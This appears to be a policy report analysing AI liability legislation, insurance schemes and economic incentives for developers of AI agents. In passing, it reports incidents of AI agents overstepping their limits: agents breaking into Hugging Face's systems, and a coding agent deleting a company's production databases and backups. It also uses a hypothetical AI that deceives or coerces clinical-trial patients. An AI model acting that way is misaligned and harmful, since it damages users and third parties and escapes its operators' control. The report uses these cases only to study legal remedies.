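The institute's two bills treat deployers in opposite ways. The ARCH Act makes only frontier developers strictly liable. It exempts deployers, integrators, resellers, cloud providers, component makers, universities and end users, though other law still applies to them. Under the product bill, any developer, distributor or deployer that helped to cause harm from a defective model may have to pay the whole award. A small clinic that bought a scheduling agent might have to pay for a flaw it could not have found, then try to recover the money from the developer.

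Both bills rest on the finding that downstream firms have little ability to test or fix the models they buy. That finding supports exempting those firms better than it supports holding them jointly liable. But a bank that strips out an agent's safeguards to make the agent faster should not be exempt. Under the ARCH Act, the developer would be strictly liable for any resulting catastrophe and could claim contribution only from other developers. The victims could still sue the bank for negligence.

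The AI LEAD Act has a better rule for this case. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified the product without permission or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, according to Mondaq, they could ask the court to drop them from the case when the developer is available, solvent and within the court's reach. The clinic could then leave the suit, and the victim would still have a developer to collect from. A foreign developer would have to name a representative in the United States before offering its system there, and the attorney general could seek a court order against one that did not, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*.

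Suppose a laboratory trains a base model, another large developer retrains it into an agent, and the agent does $2 billion of damage. Under the ARCH Act's joint liability rule for developers, the victims can collect the full $2 billion from the laboratory. If a court attributes 30 percent of the cause to the second developer, the laboratory can claim $600 million from it. If the second developer has only $100 million, the laboratory bears the other $500 million as well as its own $1.4 billion share. This gives the laboratory a strong reason to be careful about who retrains its models.

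A separate clause makes developers that publish a model's weights strictly liable for five years for "all reasonably foreseeable" catastrophic harm from any copy or derivative. The institute presents this as added responsibility, but the general clause has no time limit or foreseeability test. A developer of open models would argue that the special clause replaces the general one. If that argument succeeded, the developer would be liable for less than one that kept its weights private. A sentence stating that the special clause adds to the general one would remove the argument.

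The product bill lets a developer pass responsibility to someone who substantially altered a model, but the developer must prove that the change was unforeseeable and caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning does not shift responsibility, and neither does any change the developer should have known its release would make possible. This rule is stricter than Aguirre's modest-change test because publishing weights makes nearly every change foreseeable.

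### Defenses

Both model bills rule out the defense that an AI model acted autonomously or contrary to its design, as California law already does. The ARCH Act has no other provisions on defenses. Without a safe harbor, a laboratory that had passed every test would be as liable as one that had run none. The bill also does not cover sabotage, acts of war, or victims who contributed to the accident. Courts would probably fill some of these gaps from the common law, but the legislature should fill them itself. For example, an exception for sabotage should not apply if the developer's security was weak.

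The Hawley-Murphy bill effectively makes good safeguards a defense. This is closer to negligence than to strict liability, and a victim would again have to argue about what a reasonable laboratory does. The "reason to know" standard at least prevents a developer from avoiding liability simply by never testing its agent for hacking.

Autonomy has a graded role in the product bill, though in the test for a defect and not in the choice of systems. A court must ask whether a person really could have understood, directed and stopped the model. The controls it looks for depend on how the model works:

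- approval of each action, if the model works interactively with a person
- live monitoring and the ability to intervene, if it works under supervision
- limits set in the design, with monitoring and a way to halt it, if it works autonomously "within bounded domains"

An agent that works autonomously with no boundary fits none of these descriptions, and this case worries Aguirre most. A court might reason that an unbounded agent is defective because it lacks limits, but the bill should say so. The clause deals well with "approve" buttons that people click without reading, since a control that people can't use in realistic conditions doesn't shield the developer from liability. Chris Painter, president of METR, told senators in September that the speed and volume of agents' work often rule out detailed human supervision (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue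 AI' Incident*). If he is right, many current agents would be hard to defend under this test.

Time limits also work as defenses. The ARCH Act allows suits for six years after the injury is discovered, and the AI LEAD Act for four. The AI LEAD Act would also cover harm that happened before it passed if the suit came afterward, which Mondaq says raises due process and fairness concerns. The institute's product bill would cover existing models but only future harm, which is easier to justify because a developer can still withdraw or fix a model that is in use.

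### Contract terms that shift the cost

A strict liability rule can fail unnoticed if the developer's contracts shift the cost of liability to someone else. Dickinson Wright describes one large AI provider's updated commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

A contract term limiting the developer's liability does not bind third parties. If an online shop's agent wipes a supplier's database and causes $3 million in damage, the supplier can sue the developer because it never agreed to the term. But if the contract also requires the shop to indemnify the developer, meaning to repay whatever the developer loses in court, the shop bears the $3 million loss. The developer then has less reason to build a safer agent, and the shop may go bankrupt over a fault it could not have found.

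The ARCH Act voids any promise to indemnify a frontier developer for liability under the act, unless another frontier developer made the promise. It also overrides user agreements that require arbitration, limit liability or choose the court in advance. These protections cover only claims under the act, which must involve a catastrophe, so a "solely responsible" clause would still apply to the $3 million loss. The AI LEAD Act, the product bill, would make waivers of rights and unreasonable limits on liability unenforceable with no minimum level of harm. A March 2026 draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee would also make such terms unenforceable, as Stone (2026) explains in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*.

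There is a reasonable argument for letting large customers negotiate liability with developers. A bank that decides what an agent can access controls some of the risk better than the developer does, and a contract can reflect that. A statute could void indemnities in general but allow them for harm the customer caused by deliberate misuse or by disabling safeguards. Developers would still recover part of the cost of liability through higher prices, which is acceptable because the price of an agent would then reflect its danger.

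### Executives

Aguirre would make executives and board members personally liable for gross negligence or willful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Murphy said his bill with Hawley would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly or "face prison time". Hawley himself, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, emphasizes prosecuting companies that know their agents can commit crimes and fail to build safeguards.

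The ARCH Act may unintentionally make executives liable. Its definition of a frontier developer includes any "person" that controls one through day-to-day managerial authority over developing, training, evaluating or releasing models. It then excludes individual members of a governing body who do not exercise that authority, which implies that those who do are included. A chief executive, or a head of safety who decides when evaluations are complete, could be strictly liable, jointly with the company, for a billion-dollar loss without having done anything wrong. The drafters probably meant to reach parent companies and affiliates. The product bill has the same definition and makes the problem worse by defining "person" to include individuals.

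Strict personal liability is a bad idea, even when intended. No individual could pay such an award, and careful people would have the most reason to refuse jobs in safety. Aguirre's fault-based version targets the right conduct, such as an executive ordering a test to restart after hearing that agents have taken over a system. A statute should say expressly that strict liability falls on companies. Florida's suit against Sam Altman shows that a state does not need a special clause to sue an executive personally.

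### Orders to stop

Damages come after the harm, so a statute must also specify who can ask a court to stop a dangerous activity. The ARCH Act lets the state attorney general seek an injunction and civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation. The cap does not apply if the harm disrupts critical infrastructure, but it does apply if the harm kills 100 people, which is hard to justify. The clause also covers only "violations", but the strict liability section makes developers pay without prohibiting anything, so a developer could argue that there is no violation to stop until a catastrophe has happened. The drafter should allow injunctions against a substantial threat of catastrophic harm.

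The Hawley-Murphy bill would let federal and state attorneys general sue to block developers and operators that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offense. Covering attempts helps because a court could act after a failed break-in. Florida is testing how far a court will go without new law. According to Dickinson Wright, the state has asked for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party.

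Courts act too slowly to stop some AI incidents. The agents that entered Hugging Face needed less than 13 hours, so no court order could have arrived in time. An order might have stopped OpenAI from restarting the tests if anyone outside the company had known about them. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a faster alternative from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran. Their bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down models that the government considers too dangerous, and would require companies to build the means to comply. An agency can act in hours, but it can also act on weak evidence or for political reasons, so an emergency order should expire within days unless a judge extends it.

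### The European path

The European Parliament came close to grading strict liability by autonomy. In October 2020 it asked the European Commission to propose a regulation making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable. Its draft defined a system as high-risk if, when operating autonomously, it had significant potential to cause harm in a way that was random and beyond what people could reasonably expect. The significance of that potential depended on the severity and likelihood of the harm, how the system was used, and "the degree of autonomy of decision-making". An annex would have listed the high-risk systems.

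The draft made deployers and the firms that ran a system's technical back end jointly and severally liable. They could not have avoided liability by showing that they had taken care or that the system had acted autonomously, but events beyond anyone's control would have been a defense. The draft capped compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage and certain other losses. These caps made the liability easier to insure, but they would have left most of the harm from a catastrophe uncompensated.

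The Commission did not adopt the plan. Its AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022, would have kept liability based on fault but made fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's breach of duty caused the AI's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

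Europe is left with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. Contracts cannot exclude liability toward an injured person. The claimant must prove the damage, a defect and the link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

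The directive makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. But the maker is not liable if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a member state has removed that defense. The defense could remove much of the maker's liability for an agent with tendencies that nobody knows how to detect.

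Only individuals can claim under the directive, which covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. Hugging Face therefore could not have used it, and neither could a shop owner whose AI agent emptied the business account.

### The arguments for and against

The institute's most practical argument for strict liability is that victims would not have to prove carelessness. That is hard to prove because the developer holds the evidence of its design choices, test results and internal warnings.

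Lawmakers could also make it easier for victims to prove their cases. The institute's product bill would make developers keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years, and a court could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. Ramakrishnan would bring product liability's "malfunction doctrine", which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, into negligence law. These measures would help most victims who now lose for lack of evidence, but only strict liability would cover someone harmed by a careful developer.

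Critics consider strict liability unjust because a careful firm must pay for harm it could not reasonably have prevented. Suppose that a project has a 5 percent chance of causing $1 billion in harm, and that $10 million of precautions would cut the chance to 1 percent. Expected harm falls from $50 million to $10 million, so a sensible firm takes the precautions under either negligence or strict liability. If the accident happens anyway, the firm owes nothing under negligence, and the victims bear the loss. Under strict liability the firm bears it, though its expected damages are only a fifth of a careless rival's. Someone has to bear the remaining loss, and it is fairer to place it on the firm because the firm chose the project and the victims did not.

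The complaint about vague triggers is stronger. Parties would litigate the meaning of "significant disruption" and "capable of causing" catastrophic harm for years. Better drafting can fix most of this, though any precise threshold, like the one at 100 deaths, treats nearly identical cases differently. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* doubts that courts and state legislatures have the knowledge, resources or uniformity to set clear standards while safety practices are still changing. That objection weighs more heavily against fault-based rules, which require a judge to know what good practice is. But 50 states with different definitions of a frontier model would be a real burden, which is a reason to prefer a federal statute.

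RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), a conservative opinion piece, compares Hawley's plan to making a car manufacturer liable when robbers use its car to get away. The comparison fits misuse, because strict liability makes the developer liable even when a criminal spends weeks defeating a model's safeguards, and the ARCH Act has no exception for this. It fits poorly when an agent chooses the harmful means itself, as at Hugging Face, where no criminal was misusing the agent. A legislature could apply strict liability to what an agent does beyond its instructions and leave deliberate misuse to negligence.

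The same article warns of a chilling effect during a race with China, and several Republican senators made a similar point at the September hearing. The ARCH Act would apply to a Chinese developer whose model people use within the state, but damages would be hard to collect from a company with no American assets, so American firms would bear more of the cost. How much that would slow them depends on the size and likelihood of the harms, and a firm that expects no catastrophe should expect to pay very little.

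## Making sure that liable firms can pay

Strict liability influences a company only up to the amount the company can lose. Suppose a laboratory has $1 billion in assets and no insurance, and its agent has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 billion in damage this year. A $20 million safeguard would halve that chance and cut the expected damage by $50 million, so it is worth the price. But bankruptcy limits the laboratory's loss to $1 billion, so the safeguard would cut the laboratory's own expected loss by only $5 million, and the laboratory has no financial reason to buy it.

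A firm cannot pay more in damages than it has, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent harms larger than its assets. This is called the judgment-proof problem. A firm with $1 billion in assets that could cause $10 billion in harm will spend on prevention as though the harm were $1 billion. It also gains nothing from reducing the damage to $2 billion, which would spare other people $8 billion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

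The largest developers could pay for most accidents. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that investors were expected to value the company at more than $1 trillion. But that value depends on future profits, and a disaster could wipe out many of those profits just when victims needed the money. Anthropic warns in the October 2026 filing that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Smaller laboratories are less able to pay, and cheaper training lets more of them build strong models.

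No fund is large enough to cover the worst cases. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would come to $10 trillion. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate.

### Insurance that rises with the tier

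A legislature could require developers to carry insurance. If the laboratory had to buy $10 billion of cover, an insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $100 million a year, or $50 million with the safeguard in place. The $20 million safeguard would then cost less than it saved in premiums.

This works only if the insurer can tell whether the safeguard exists and is effective. If it can't, insurance makes the laboratory less careful, because the laboratory no longer risks its own $1 billion. Economists call this loss of caution moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists the usual defenses against it: deductibles, premiums based on each customer's risk, monitoring, safety conditions, and refusing to pay after gross negligence. Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though he says it did not fund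 the paper.

Insurance also helps with overconfidence. Trout (2024) points out in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the firms that push ahead fastest are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger. An optimistic founder may not worry about a distant lawsuit but still has to pay a premium every year.

The required amount of insurance could rise with the risk tier. A statute might require none in Tiers 0 and 1, a fixed sum in Tier 2, and as much as insurers will sell in Tier 3. Weil would instead scale the requirement to a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to a talk announcement from Harvard College (2026). His measure is better for a narrow virology model, which the tiers would not require to be insured even though its misuse could kill many people.

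A developer could also prove that it has the funds by posting a bond or putting cash in a trust that its other creditors cannot claim. A promise to pay from its ordinary accounts would add nothing, since a catastrophe would empty them. Trout would likewise bar "pure captives", insurance companies owned by the one firm they insure. He would limit the requirement to the catastrophic risks of a few major developers, because customers and ordinary lawsuits already pressure firms over smaller accidents.

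### What insurers sell and what they exclude

A duty to insure works only if firms can buy the cover, so a law that demanded $10 billion of insurance today would amount to a ban. The reinsurer Munich Re offers a policy for errors by AI models with a limit of $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover but that it "doesn't exist on planet Earth". *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

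Insurers are preparing to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American market, published optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes general liability coverage for bodily injury, property damage and advertising claims involving generative AI. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

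An insurer that files an exclusion can choose whether to use it, and Bloomberg Law describes the actual rollout as limited. AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Berkley's wording goes furthest, and National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* quotes its "absolute" exclusion for claims arising from any person's actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI.

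Most insurance cover for AI is currently unintended. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90 percent of insured AI risk is covered by policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. Marsh, the largest broker, told insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look elsewhere for cover if insurers did so.

Other insurers are writing policies specifically for agents. Cowbell will sell one to American businesses from January 1, 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). It will pay when an AI tool exceeds its authorized scope, acts without a required approval or fails to stay within its controls. If the online shop's agent were tricked into sending fraudulent payments, or got stuck in a loop and ran up huge usage charges, this policy could cover the loss. The article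 gives no limit or price for the policy, and the accounts of Munich Re's policy don't mention a premium.

The terms of these insurance policies matter as much as the headline coverage. Some cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, which suits a hiring tool better than a general agent. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain, and that could rule out every large language model. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) warns that a $5 million cyber policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

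Insurance may also cover less when AI is more autonomous. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. Because the agent used valid credentials, a cyber policy designed for intrusions might not pay. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* reports that insurers are starting to distinguish supervised AI from fully autonomous systems. The article recommends that they also ask whether a named person is accountable for each agent and what limits its access. A statute graded by autonomy would therefore use a distinction that insurers are beginning to draw.

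If a rogue agent attacks another company, the victim's cyber policy may well cover the attack, according to Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), but the operator's policy may not cover what the operator owes the victim. Insurers worry most about facing many claims at once. An Aon executive has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company, but not thousands of claims caused by a failure in one widely used model. Some AI industry officials have called for the federal government to backstop the insurance market.

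### How nuclear insurance works

The United States faced the same problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. Private insurers could not cover a major reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without limits on their liability. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to the end of 2065.

The law makes the reactor's owner assume all liability for nuclear damage to the public. After a severe release of radiation, the owner must also waive most of its legal defenses. People who live nearby do not have to work out whether a pump maker or a builder was to blame. The money comes in layers, which Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out:

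| Layer | Who pays | Amount per accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The site's insurers | $500 million |
| Industry pool | All 95 reactors, up to $158 million each | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | The same reactors, 5 percent more each | About $0.75 billion |
| Anything above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

Owners pay into the pool only after an accident whose damages exceed the first layer of cover. Payments are limited to $24.7 million a year per reactor, so collecting the full $158 million from each reactor's owners would take more than six years. The average premium for the first layer was about $1.5 million per site in 2025, or 0.3 percent of the cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

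After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated. The insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, the most for any accident under the act. No American accident has drawn on the second layer, the pool, so it is untested.

Trout's 2024 paper would apply this scheme to AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly and exclusively liable for events that caused, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. They would have to carry insurance for such events, and the law would cap their liability. He argues that nuclear insurers act as private regulators because they send engineers to inspect plants. The plants' owners also police one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. When one utility didn't act on the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and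 the regulator, and the utility's top executives were fired as a result.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), by Trout and two co-authors, proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers, that would enforce standards and review incidents. Each company would have a reason to watch its rivals, since it would help pay for their accidents. But the nuclear pool is spread across 95 reactors, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Five companies would each have to promise $3 billion to match it. Google could manage that more easily than a start-up, so contributions would have to depend on size. A mutual could also set terms that kept newcomers out, although Trout's 2024 paper presents mutuals and premium regulation as the two remedies for an insurer's monopoly.

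### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics of Price-Anderson say the cap makes nuclear power look cheaper than it is, because somebody else bears the cost of the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The act would limit liability for a similar American accident involving three reactors to $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims are sure to get that money quickly, which an ordinary lawsuit against a bankrupt utility would not guarantee.

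Trout also argues that every firm's liability is already limited by what it owns, so a cap set well above that, with insurance up to the cap, leaves victims better off. He doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would only reduce how much development they did. Aguirre, who wants fewer such systems built, would see that reduction as a benefit.

Trout's argument works for a laboratory worth $1 billion but not for one worth $1 trillion, which might be able to pay more than the cap. A cap like the one on nuclear liability would protect that company at the victims' expense. A drafter can avoid this by requiring a fixed amount of insurance and leaving liability above that amount uncapped, because insurers need a limit on what they owe but developers do not.

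### Pricing accidents that have never happened

Insurers usually set prices from past claims, but they have no record of AI catastrophes. Nuclear insurers had the same problem, so they modeled how a reactor could fail. AI Frontiers' *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* cites the federal terrorism insurance program, which requires insurers to estimate every year what they would lose in attacks that have never happened.

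These precedents show that insurers can price a rare event if they understand how it would unfold. They can estimate a car bomb's effects from physics and a building's location, but nobody has a comparable model of an AI agent that chooses its own methods. Either insurers would add a large margin to early premiums to cover their ignorance, or competition for customers would push premiums too low. A legislature could start with a modest requirement and raise it as insurers gained experience with smaller claims.

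### Punitive damages for disasters that did not happen

Weil proposes charging in advance for harms that no insurer can cover. When an AI system causes a small accident that reveals a larger danger, the court would award the victim's actual losses (compensatory damages) and add punitive damages for the disaster that might have happened. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives or coerces patients into joining, and some fall ill and sue. The harm in this case is small, but a system that deceives people in this way might have done far more damage.

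Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's punitive award:

*S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)*

*N* is the expected harm too large to compensate, as a reasonable developer would have estimated it when training or releasing the system. *C_P* is the victim's own compensatory damages, and *C_T* is the expected total of compensable harm from the system. *E_P* measures how closely this kind of accident is linked to the disaster. It is 1 if precautions that halve the accident's expected harm also halve the risk of disaster, and 0.2 if they cut that risk by only 10 percent. *E_A* is the average of this measure across all the system's compensable harms.

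Suppose the clinical trial system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $10 million a life, *N* is $1 billion. Suppose also that it did $50 million of ordinary harm, split between deceived patients and people it overbilled by mistake. The average link *E_A*, weighted by the size of the harm, is 0.4.

| | Deceived patients | Overbilled people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harm | $10 million | $40 million |
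| Link to disaster (*E_P*) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Share of ordinary harm | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Relative link (*E_P ÷ E_A*) | 2.5 | 0.625 |
| Punitive damages | $500 million | $500 million |
| Punitive damages per dollar of harm | $50 | $12.50 |

The awards add up to *N*, so the developer pays for the risk it took even though the disaster never happened. Preventing deception saves the developer four times as much per dollar of harm as preventing billing errors. Weil suggests that a statute direct part of the punitive damages to an AI safety fund, to avoid windfalls for a few plaintiffs.

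A developer might respond by preventing small accidents without reducing the chance of a large one, which would also remove the warnings that small accidents give. Weil replies in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that juries should give heavy weight to the link between small accidents and large ones. But the formula uses that link only to divide *N* among the victims, so a developer that prevented every compensable accident would owe nothing, however dangerous its system remained.

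American law would also have to change. Courts now require malice or recklessness for punitive damages. A legislature could remove that requirement but not the constitutional limits. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards above nine times the compensatory damages would be valid, but the deceived patients would get 50 times theirs. In 2007 it barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case.

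It is harder to say whether juries can estimate *N* at all. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil told Filan that juries already put figures on pain and suffering, and that rough estimates are good enough if they are not biased in one direction. Tests could help by estimating whether a system can cause a particular disaster and how likely it is to try.

But experts' estimates of the risk differ enormously. Counting only the 8 billion people alive today, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction makes *N* $80 billion, and a one-in-a-billion chance makes it $80 million. Even if juries' errors are unbiased, they don't cancel out, because a company can't pay more than it is worth. If the right figure is $80 billion, and half of juries set it at zero and half at $160 billion, a company worth $40 billion pays $20 billion on average, a quarter of what it should.

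A developer may therefore be unable to pay the punitive damages meant to solve the judgment-proof problem. Weil would use insurance to reduce this risk. He would start by treating harms above about $10 billion as uninsurable and counting them in *N*, because he understands that to be roughly the limit of current policies. A developer that proved it had a $100 billion policy could raise the threshold to that amount, which would reduce its punitive damages. The punitive damages themselves may remain uninsured, since some states do not let insurers pay them. Cowbell's policy, for instance, covers them only where the law permits.

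A statute could have a regulator set *N* when a developer applies to release a system, so that juries wouldn't have to make the hardest estimate. They would only have to divide *N* among the victims, and the developer would know the amount before deciding whether to release the system.

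## Estimating whether graded liability moves firms from agents to tools

Aguirre expects liability to change what companies build, as well as how carefully they build it. He writes that higher liability for dangerous combinations "creates natural incentives for safer alternatives". His stronger prediction is that companies would probably hold off on full AGI until they could make it trustworthy, safe and controllable, because their leaders would be at risk. The weaker prediction comes true if some firms sell a passive or narrow product where they would otherwise have sold an agent.

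Both predictions assume that:

- firms expect to pay when their agents do harm
- the expected payment is larger than the extra profit from an agent
- firms can build a tool that customers will accept instead
- competitors face the same rule
- firms respond by changing the product, and not by relabeling it or keeping the agent for their own use

Aguirre doubts that ordinary lawsuits would deter AI companies, because he expects them to take years and end in fines too small to matter. He therefore wants executives to be personally liable. But he limits this to serious misconduct, so it wouldn't stop a careful executive from approving an agent.

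### Care and the amount of activity

Economists distinguish the precautions a firm takes from how much of a risky activity it does. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that both rules can lead a firm to take the right precautions, but only strict liability also gives it a reason to do less of the activity.

One of his examples is a taxi company. Suppose sensible precautions cost $1 a trip, and each trip still does an average of $3 of harm to pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful company pays nothing for accidents, so its fares include the $1 but not the $3. A passenger who values a trip at $2 after fuel and wages will take it, even though the precautions and harm total $4. Under strict liability the fare rises by $3, so the passenger doesn't take the taxi.

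Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the result in symbols. A firm carries on its activity *z* times and gains *b(z)*. Each time, it spends *x* on care, and an accident that does harm *h* happens with probability *p(x)*. Society does best when this is as large as possible:

*b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)*

Under strict liability, the firm's profit equals that expression, so the firm chooses the best level of care, *x\**, and the best amount of activity. Under negligence, a firm that takes care *x\** owes nothing, so it keeps adding trips until one more is worth only *x\**. It should stop when one more is worth *x\* + p(x\*)h*.

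Building an agent instead of a tool is mostly a choice about which activity to engage in. A court in a negligence case can ask whether the developer tested and monitored its agent, but not whether it should have built one at all. Negligence liability also doesn't cover precautions that courts cannot observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example) or, perhaps, how closely a developer's staff read the agents' logs.

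A court could treat the choice between an agent and a tool as a question of care rather than activity. If a chat version of a product did the same job almost as well, the court might decide that a reasonable developer would have sold that version. Negligence would then push firms toward tools too. The Future of Life Institute's product bill goes partway toward this approach with its test of human control.

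The effect also depends on who is harmed. Shavell found that the liability rule makes no difference when the victims are customers who know the risk, because they subtract it from what they will pay. For example, a shop owner who knows that an agent sometimes empties bank accounts will pay less for it. Strangers don't buy the product, so the risk to them doesn't lower its price. Strict liability should therefore influence developers mainly through harm to strangers and through risks that customers underestimate.

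### One firm's choice

Suppose a firm can build either an agent or a tool. The agent would earn 100 but, even with reasonable care, would have a 1 percent chance of doing 2,000 in harm to outsiders, an expected harm of 20. The tool would earn 90, do no harm and stay under fault-based liability.

| Situation | Agent, after expected damages | Tool | The firm builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | 100 | 90 | Agent |
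| Strict liability, and the firm can pay in full | 100 − 20 = 80 | 90 | Tool |
| Strict liability, with only 500 in assets | 100 − 5 = 95 | 90 | Agent |
| Strict liability, and an exempt foreign rival takes 30 of the tool's earnings | 50 − 10 = 40 | 60 | Tool |
| Strict liability, and the rival takes 60 of the tool's earnings | 50 − 10 = 40 | 30 | Agent |

The firm switches to the tool when its expected payment exceeds 10, the extra profit from the agent. A firm with 500 in assets can lose no more than that, so its expected payment is only 5. This is the judgment-proof problem, and it affects any firm with less than 1,000 in assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes an acute case in AI legal services, which young companies with limited funds often provide. Many of these companies also limit their liability by contract.

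The last two rows assume that a foreign rival sells an agent to the same customers and that the courts cannot collect from it. If the home firm also sells an agent, the two split the market, and the home firm earns 50 and expects to pay 10 in damages. If it sells a tool, it loses the customers who prefer the rival's agent, but it will stay with the tool as long as it still earns more than 40. The rival then sells agents to everyone who wants one, so outsiders may still face an expected harm of up to 20, with less chance of compensation. A law can therefore change what every domestic firm builds without making the public much safer.

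Small changes to the other numbers also reverse the result. If victims recover only 40 percent of the harm, because some never learn what hurt them, the expected payment falls to 8 and the firm builds the agent. If the agent would earn 115, the firm keeps 95 under strict liability and also builds the agent. An economist would approve of the second choice, since the agent is worth more than the tool even after subtracting the harm it causes. Aguirre would not, and preventing it would require licensing or a ban.

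The safe harbor can also distort the choice between tools and agents. Suppose the tool has a 1 percent chance of doing 1,500 in harm, as a chemistry model might if a poisoner could use it. A careful maker would pay none of the expected 15, so the firm would still choose the tool, which is worth 90 to it, over the agent, which is worth 80. After counting all the harm, however, the tool is worth 75 and the agent 80. Graded liability works better than holding all makers strictly liable only if tools do much less harm than agents even when their makers are careful.

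### When liability drives firms out

The clearest evidence that liability can make firms leave a market comes from medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after widespread problems with its products. Patients then sued DuPont, which had sold Vitek a polymer and had far more money. Silicone suppliers faced similar suits over breast implants. Worried about more suits, large suppliers began cutting off sales of materials to makers of all kinds of implants.

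*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares implants with other medical devices, using American patents applied for between 1985 and 1995 and leaving out jaw and breast implants. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 percent relative to the other devices. The decline was smaller for foreign implant makers, which could more easily buy materials elsewhere, and device approvals showed the same pattern. Congress exempted the suppliers in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

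Little of the lost research moved to other devices, so the total amount of innovation fell. Aguirre writes that good regulation instead changes the direction of innovation without changing its amount. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost at least $4.1 billion a year, before counting any benefit from fewer failures.

They suggest the same thing could happen in AI and robotics. A developer that sells a general model to thousands of companies is in a position like DuPont's. It could refuse to serve companies that build agents for hospitals or payments and keep all its other customers. This would move the market away from agents, but it would also cut off careful builders, much as implant makers with sound products lost their materials. A laboratory that expects most of its growth to come from agents would give up much more than DuPont did, because implants were a small part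 of DuPont's business.

A later study, *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024), examines companies sued over their own products by following 45 leading device makers from 1995 to 2020. Large groups of lawsuits lasted about seven years on average, and while one was active, a sued company was about 40 percent less likely to seek approval for a new device in the same category. Its rivals in that category slowed less. The decline did not spread to other categories, even closely related ones, and ended soon after the litigation did. Devices released during and after the suits were linked to fewer deaths and injuries.

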